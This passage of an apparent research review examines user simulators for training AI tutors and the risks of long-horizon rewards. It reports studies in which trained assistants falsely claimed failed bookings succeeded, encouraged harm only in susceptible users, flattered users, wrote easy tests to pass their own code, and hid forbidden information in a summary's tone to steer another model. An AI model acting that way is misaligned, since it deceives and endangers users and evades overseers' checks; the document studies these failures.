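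Part of the first gap is probably regression to the mean, since a task that fails five times in a row may have failed by chance. That wouldn't explain the second gap. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7). A tutor trained with such a simulator could suit some students much better than others.

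The evidence is more favorable when simulators only have to predict people's ratings. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated users with 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When simulators worked from a profile of the user, their ratings had a correlation above 0.7 with human ratings and cost 3% as much. They could help narrow down a long list of tutors, although a student's rating of a tutor doesn't measure what the student learned.

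### Whether training gains reach people

Those studies used simulators to test assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used them for training and then checked the results with people. Each training run started from the same small assistant, and only the simulated user changed. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model further trained on real users' messages. AI judges scored each finished conversation, and the score was the reward.

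The researchers then paired each trained assistant with simulators it hadn't met. In the table, the first three rows are the judges' scores out of 100. The last row shows how often people preferred the trained assistant's reply to the untrained one's:

| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with imitating user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
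| Imitating user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second imitating user, built from other data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training an assistant with the role-playing user raised its score by 20 points when the same simulated user tested it, but people noticed no improvement. People did notice an improvement from training with the imitating user, and they preferred that assistant to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

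Suh and colleagues suggest that testing with a second simulator can partly substitute for testing with people. Their test with a second simulator ranked the two trained assistants correctly, but it also showed a 12-point gain for the role-playing version that didn't appear with people. The judges may partly explain that gain, because the ones used in training apparently scored these tests too, and an assistant can learn to do well with a particular judge as well as a particular simulator. A stricter test would change both the simulator and the judges.

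Role-playing users can still be good enough for some purposes. CollabLLM was also trained with one, and people were more satisfied with it than with the original model. The two projects used different rewards and starting models, so it's hard to say why only one of the gains carried over to real people. Combining simulators may also help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks, and found that combining two with different strengths matched real users more closely than using either alone.

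In the study with people, 283 participants worked on pieces of writing such as blog posts. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one, and continued from there. This series of single-turn comparisons shows that training on simulated conversations can produce replies people prefer on sight, but not whether the participants became better writers. On a separate benchmark, the imitating user's advantage over the role-playing one was large for creative writing but not statistically significant for mathematics and programming.

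### Simulating particular students

To stand in for a real student in tutoring, a simulated student must make the mistakes that student would make and respond to help. In *StudentSim*, Yang and colleagues measured these two abilities separately in simulations of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 mathematics students. They first trained one model per subject on the records of many learners, then trained a copy for each of the 60 on that person's records.

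Fidelity is how closely the simulator's response matches what the person actually did, such as the chess move they played. Responsiveness is how often the simulator corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance. Both run from 0 to 1:

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
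| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Fidelity and responsiveness are separate abilities. Maia2, a program trained to predict human chess moves, reached a fidelity of 0.45 but a responsiveness of only 0.27, because it can't take guidance as input. StudentSim's advantage in fidelity is large in chess but small in mathematics, where there were only 15 students.

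Responsiveness needs more caution because it compares the simulator's answers with the correct answer, not with the student's. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance for the study, so the real learners never saw it and we don't know how they would have responded. A simulated student that followed every hint would score 1. Suppose real players find the right move 60% of the time after such a hint. StudentSim's 0.91 would then be further from the truth than GPT-5.4's 0.72. Yang and colleagues chose this measure because a tutor can't learn from a simulator that ignores guidance. That is a fair reason, but a simulator that accepts guidance too easily would reward a tutor for hints that don't work.

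The chess tutor was trained with the shared model as the student, not the individual copies, so we can't tell from its good ratings by chess players whether simulating particular students helps. The eight raters gave its guidance 3.31 out of 5, compared with 3.08 for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 2.99 for the tutor before this training. They judged the text of the guidance, and no learner used it.

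### Simulating what a student keeps

One way to simulate lasting skill is to store it outside the language model. *Model Human Learners* (2025) argues for computational models of learning, which change with practice, so that course designers can try out an experiment on them before paying to run it with people. The simulated student in PEARL also has a stored record of what it has mastered.

A stored record lets a simulated student retain what it learns, but the developer has to decide how each lesson changes that record. If recorded mastery rises whenever the student reads a clear explanation, finished answers will look like good teaching, but if it rises only after the student makes an attempt, hints will look better. Unless the rule comes from data on real students, the developer has assumed the answer to the question that training was supposed to settle.

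Such data are scarce. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) cites a review that found a lack of systematic research on whether simulated learner data are valid. The simulation in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a method for choosing a student's next problem, is based on records from 43 pilot students. Its results hold only if the model of learning fitted to those records is accurate.

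Developers can also limit simulated users to helping configure a system that then learns from real people. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) describes a tutor that chose among four kinds of support for children. The researchers used simulated students to pick technical settings, such as the size of the tutor's neural network, and the tutor then learned from real children. A mistake in the simulation might have slowed that learning, but the tutor could still correct for it using the children's responses.

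Studies can measure results in real schools, even over months. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* reports on a five-month high-school trial by Chung and colleagues, in which students did better on an unaided final exam if reinforcement learning had chosen their practice problems than if they had followed a fixed sequence. However, the policy chose the problems, not what the tutor said about them.

### What a convincing validation would show

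How to validate a simulator depends on its purpose, as Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues argued about simulated learners before language models became the usual way to build them. A simulator used to train a tutor needs to favor the replies that lead to better later results for real students, even if its own messages wouldn't pass for a teenager's.

Researchers could check this by running the experiment described earlier for testing teachers' foresight, but with the simulator making the predictions instead. The test would probably be demanding. To match the Turkish experiment, a simulator would have to do better during practice with the answer-giving chatbot than with books alone, then worse on the exam. A language model trained on the published paper might reproduce that pattern from memory, so the test should use unpublished results.

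One correct prediction would be weak evidence that a simulator works, since guessing would be right half the time. If the simulator picked the better reply in 15 of 20 experiments, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing would be about 2%. Each experiment could need well over a thousand students per group if the effects are small, so this kind of validation is worthwhile only if the simulator can then be trusted on comparisons nobody has run.

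A simulator can also become unreliable over time. Suh and colleagues point out that it has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant. A simulator checked against tutors that ask two questions may be badly wrong about one that has learned to ask twelve. As a cheaper routine check, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking holds. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to test it. For a tutor, the smaller set of tasks would need to include an unaided test some time after the lesson, with enough students of different kinds to show whose learning the simulator gets wrong.

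## Longer horizons and influence over the user

The main objection to longer horizons would remain even if a simulator predicted real students perfectly. If a developer rewards an assistant for how a user feels or behaves later, the assistant is rewarded for any change in the user that raises the score. Suppose a tutor is rewarded for the student's satisfaction at the end of a course. The tutor can raise that satisfaction by teaching well, but also by persuading the student that conditional probability is beyond most people and that half marks would be a fine result.

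### Which self should judge

The usual definition of a reply's value assumes the user's standards stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They let the reward depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges events. This state can change during the conversation, partly because of what the assistant does, so the same student can score the same lesson differently at different times.

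Here are some invented scores out of 10 for the tutor:

| What happens | Score by the student's original standards | Score by lowered standards |
|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 3 | 5 |
| Tutor teaches well | 6 | 7 |
| Tutor lowers expectations | 2 | 9 |

A well-taught student keeps the original standards and gives a final score of 6. A student whose expectations have fallen gives a 9, but the score would be 2 by the original standards. Training on the final score therefore favors lowering expectations over teaching.

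Carroll and colleagues say that letting a person's final self judge gives the assistant "carte blanche" to influence that person, because the views of their earlier selves don't count. They consider standard RLHF similar, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

Letting the original self judge can be just as bad. A student who at first wants only finished homework may mark down every hint, including ones they would later be glad of. Training on these ratings would lock in the student's first opinions. The original self can also want something the later self will hate. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant encourages him to become one, and he then dislikes the life.

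The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts. One uses the person's view at each moment, and another uses the views the person would have come to hold without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues find that every rule either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. Under their own most cautious proposal, an assistant is acceptable only if every version of the person that could arise would be at least as well off as with no assistant. In the table, good teaching passes this test, but lowering expectations fails because the original self prefers no tutor (3) to a discouraging one (2). However, teaching would also fail if even one possible version of the student would rather have been left alone.

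Tutoring is meant to change what students know and how they think, so a ban on all influence would not work for a tutor. Carroll and colleagues cite educational assistants as a case where influencing the user may be the system's main purpose.

### What the horizon changes

A short horizon prevents some manipulation because the model can't learn plans in training that take longer than the horizon. Unfortunately, this also applies to good plans. Carroll and colleagues give manipulating someone's preferences and teaching them a complex concept as examples of influence that takes several steps.

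Over a longer horizon, the later rewards from influencing a user can also outweigh an initial loss. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them at first but comes to like them after seeing one. If Bob's opinion at each moment supplies the reward, the first theory gets −100 points and each later one gets +100. Over two steps the gain cancels the loss, but over three or more, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the best strategy. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who has two possible states and cannot return to the first after entering the second. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

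In other cases, a longer horizon discourages harmful influence by including its later effects in the reward. A recommendation system that maximizes the next click will favor clickbait, but a system rewarded over a longer period loses reward for clickbait as users stop trusting its suggestions. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Neither short nor long horizons are safe in general, and a developer would have to know which kinds of influence are possible in a particular use and how long they take to increase reward.

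### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see what an assistant would learn from exploitable users. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of training, the researchers generated new conversations with the updated assistant and repeated the process.

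The experiments used four situations: therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions. In the booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted to hear that these were fine. The original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, and the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

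Real people seeking therapy would often reward honest advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated this part with mostly sensible users. Only 2% gave positive ratings to harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The assistant learned to encourage harm in the susceptible users and give the others appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An average over all users would also show little of the harm, because the susceptible group accounted for only 2% of conversations.

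The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75%, but this did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. It improved scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

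These are early results from small models, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the experiment shows the danger of exploitable feedback more than the danger of long horizons. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, harmful behavior didn't increase significantly. Williams and colleagues think their training was too unstable at that length to exploit the longer horizon, so the theoretical worry remains largely untested.

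The experiment does suggest one advantage of single-turn comparisons by paid annotators. An assistant usually knows nothing about the annotator, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person, whereas it may know a good deal about a user who rates their own conversation.

### Evidence from real users

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined how users rated real conversations that could disempower them by distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Where there was evidence that the distortion had actually happened, ratings were well below average for distorted value judgments and actions, but still above average for distorted beliefs. People may find it easier to notice that they have acted against their own values than that they hold a false belief. The study can't show how the same users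 would have rated a better reply.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. In a live experiment, participants talked with an AI model about a real conflict from their past. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Sycophancy also increased people's trust in the model, which might lead them to use it again.

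It is less clear how much of this flattery comes from training on preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases it when flattering replies are overrepresented among the replies that score well. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every saved stage of fully open training pipelines and concludes that it arises mainly before preference training, when models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Both could be right, because the proof gives the conditions for an increase but not the share of the final level that the increase explains. If most of the flattery arises before preference training, a developer who removes the preference data will still have a flattering assistant, and one who adds a long-horizon reward may be starting with a model that can already raise that reward easily by flattering users.

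### Foresight without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the horizon short and getting the foresight from an overseer. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." At history s, the policy learns to choose the reply y with the highest value of

r_I(s, y) + r_A(s, y),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the reply improves future prospects. The policy gets nothing from what happens afterwards. If the tutor tells a student that half marks would be fine, a high satisfaction score ten lessons later does nothing to reinforce that message. It earns only the overseer's approval, which will probably be low.

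The method prevents what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high reward through behavior the designer wouldn't want. A step that only makes sense as part of such a plan earns no extra reward, so the overseer doesn't need to detect the plan.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but very easy, and code that passed them without solving the full problem. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's later success. This model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

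A single-turn comparison by a rater who thinks ahead works in much the same way as MONA, and the main weakness of both is that the evaluator may predict wrongly. If the overseer wrongly expects a hint to confuse students, the tutor learns to avoid that hint, even if it would have helped many of them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will miss some good actions for this reason. They give the example of Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move because the overseer wouldn't see its value.

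A developer could try to improve the overseer's foresight by simulating what follows each reply, as look-ahead labels do. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this gives up much of the protection. They tested it on a loan task where a model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it. In the data, nationality helped predict the right decision. When approval was based on how a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, and the copy used that signal in its decisions. A tutor trained on look-ahead labels could similarly learn to lower a simulated student's expectations if the label depended on that student's satisfaction.

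It may be safer to inform the overseer through separate studies of teaching. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to draw on extensive research, as long as it doesn't depend on the observed results of the agent's own action. An overseer who had read a good trial comparing hints with answers could approve of hints without seeing how the student did.

They also describe a compromise that counts rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and relies on approval after that. A tutor might get credit for the student's next two answers, plus the overseer's estimate of the effect on the exam. In a small grid world, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when approval was noisier, but even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it performed well without cheating.

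In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in that grid world with approval from a trained model. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he thinks the agent had not learned enough. The result still shows that an agent can fail to cheat because it has learned very little.

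MONA doesn't prevent flattery within a single reply, since a reply can still win approval by misleading the overseer. Liang and colleagues address that problem by showing raters a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues consider this risky for future systems because it can bring back multi-step reward hacking. They designed MONA for systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and for now they recommend closer monitoring of deployed systems instead of MONA.

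### Measures that are harder to inflate

The risk of a longer horizon also depends on what the developer measures at the end of it:

| Measure | How influence could raise it without helping | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end of the conversation | Flattery, false promises, lowered expectations | Very little, because the user hasn't yet tried the result |
| Return visits | Flattery, dependence, unfinished help | Users may leave if the help fails in ways they notice |
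| A considered judgment weeks later | Lasting changes in beliefs or standards | What the user has found out since |
| An unaided test | Leaked questions, narrow drilling | The mark doesn't depend on the student's opinion |

End-of-conversation satisfaction is the easiest measure to inflate, as the shopping assistants that made false claims about televisions showed. Flattery may also raise return visits, which look more objective because they record what people do. Good teaching may lower them, since a student who has mastered conditional probability has one less reason to come back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict "Love Reactions," a positive response that users can give to a reply. These reactions correlated with long-term retention, but the paper warns that a reward model trained on them alone would mainly capture positive tone. Anderson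 and colleagues add that companies' retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better for the person.

A user's judgment weeks later is more reliable if events have given them a reason to reconsider. Someone who buys a television can check its resolution. But a student who still believes half marks are all anyone can expect will be as satisfied with the lesson after a month as on the day.

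An unaided test avoids this problem because being pleased with the tutor doesn't help a student count the dice rolls. But the tutor must have no control over the test, because a model that writes its own test can learn to write an easy one.

Many of the problems people bring to an assistant have no such test. For example, if an accountant is thinking of retraining as a nurse, a quiz could check whether she knows how long the training takes and what it costs, but there is no correct answer against which to check her decision. We could ask her five years later whether she is glad she retrained, but by then the new career, and perhaps the assistant, will have changed her.

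For such cases, Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring regret, clarity and progress toward the person's own goals. They also suggest qualities that a rater can check in a single reply, such as whether it helps the person tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider another perspective, and supports them without endorsing everything they say. Researchers would still need to show that these qualities lead to better outcomes.

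Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whose standards count. A user could ask for a concierge that does what it's told, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them, and could change the setting or overrule the assistant at any time. The accountant would have some say in how much influence to accept. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people's choices. A developer that makes the coach the default chooses it for everyone who never opens the settings.
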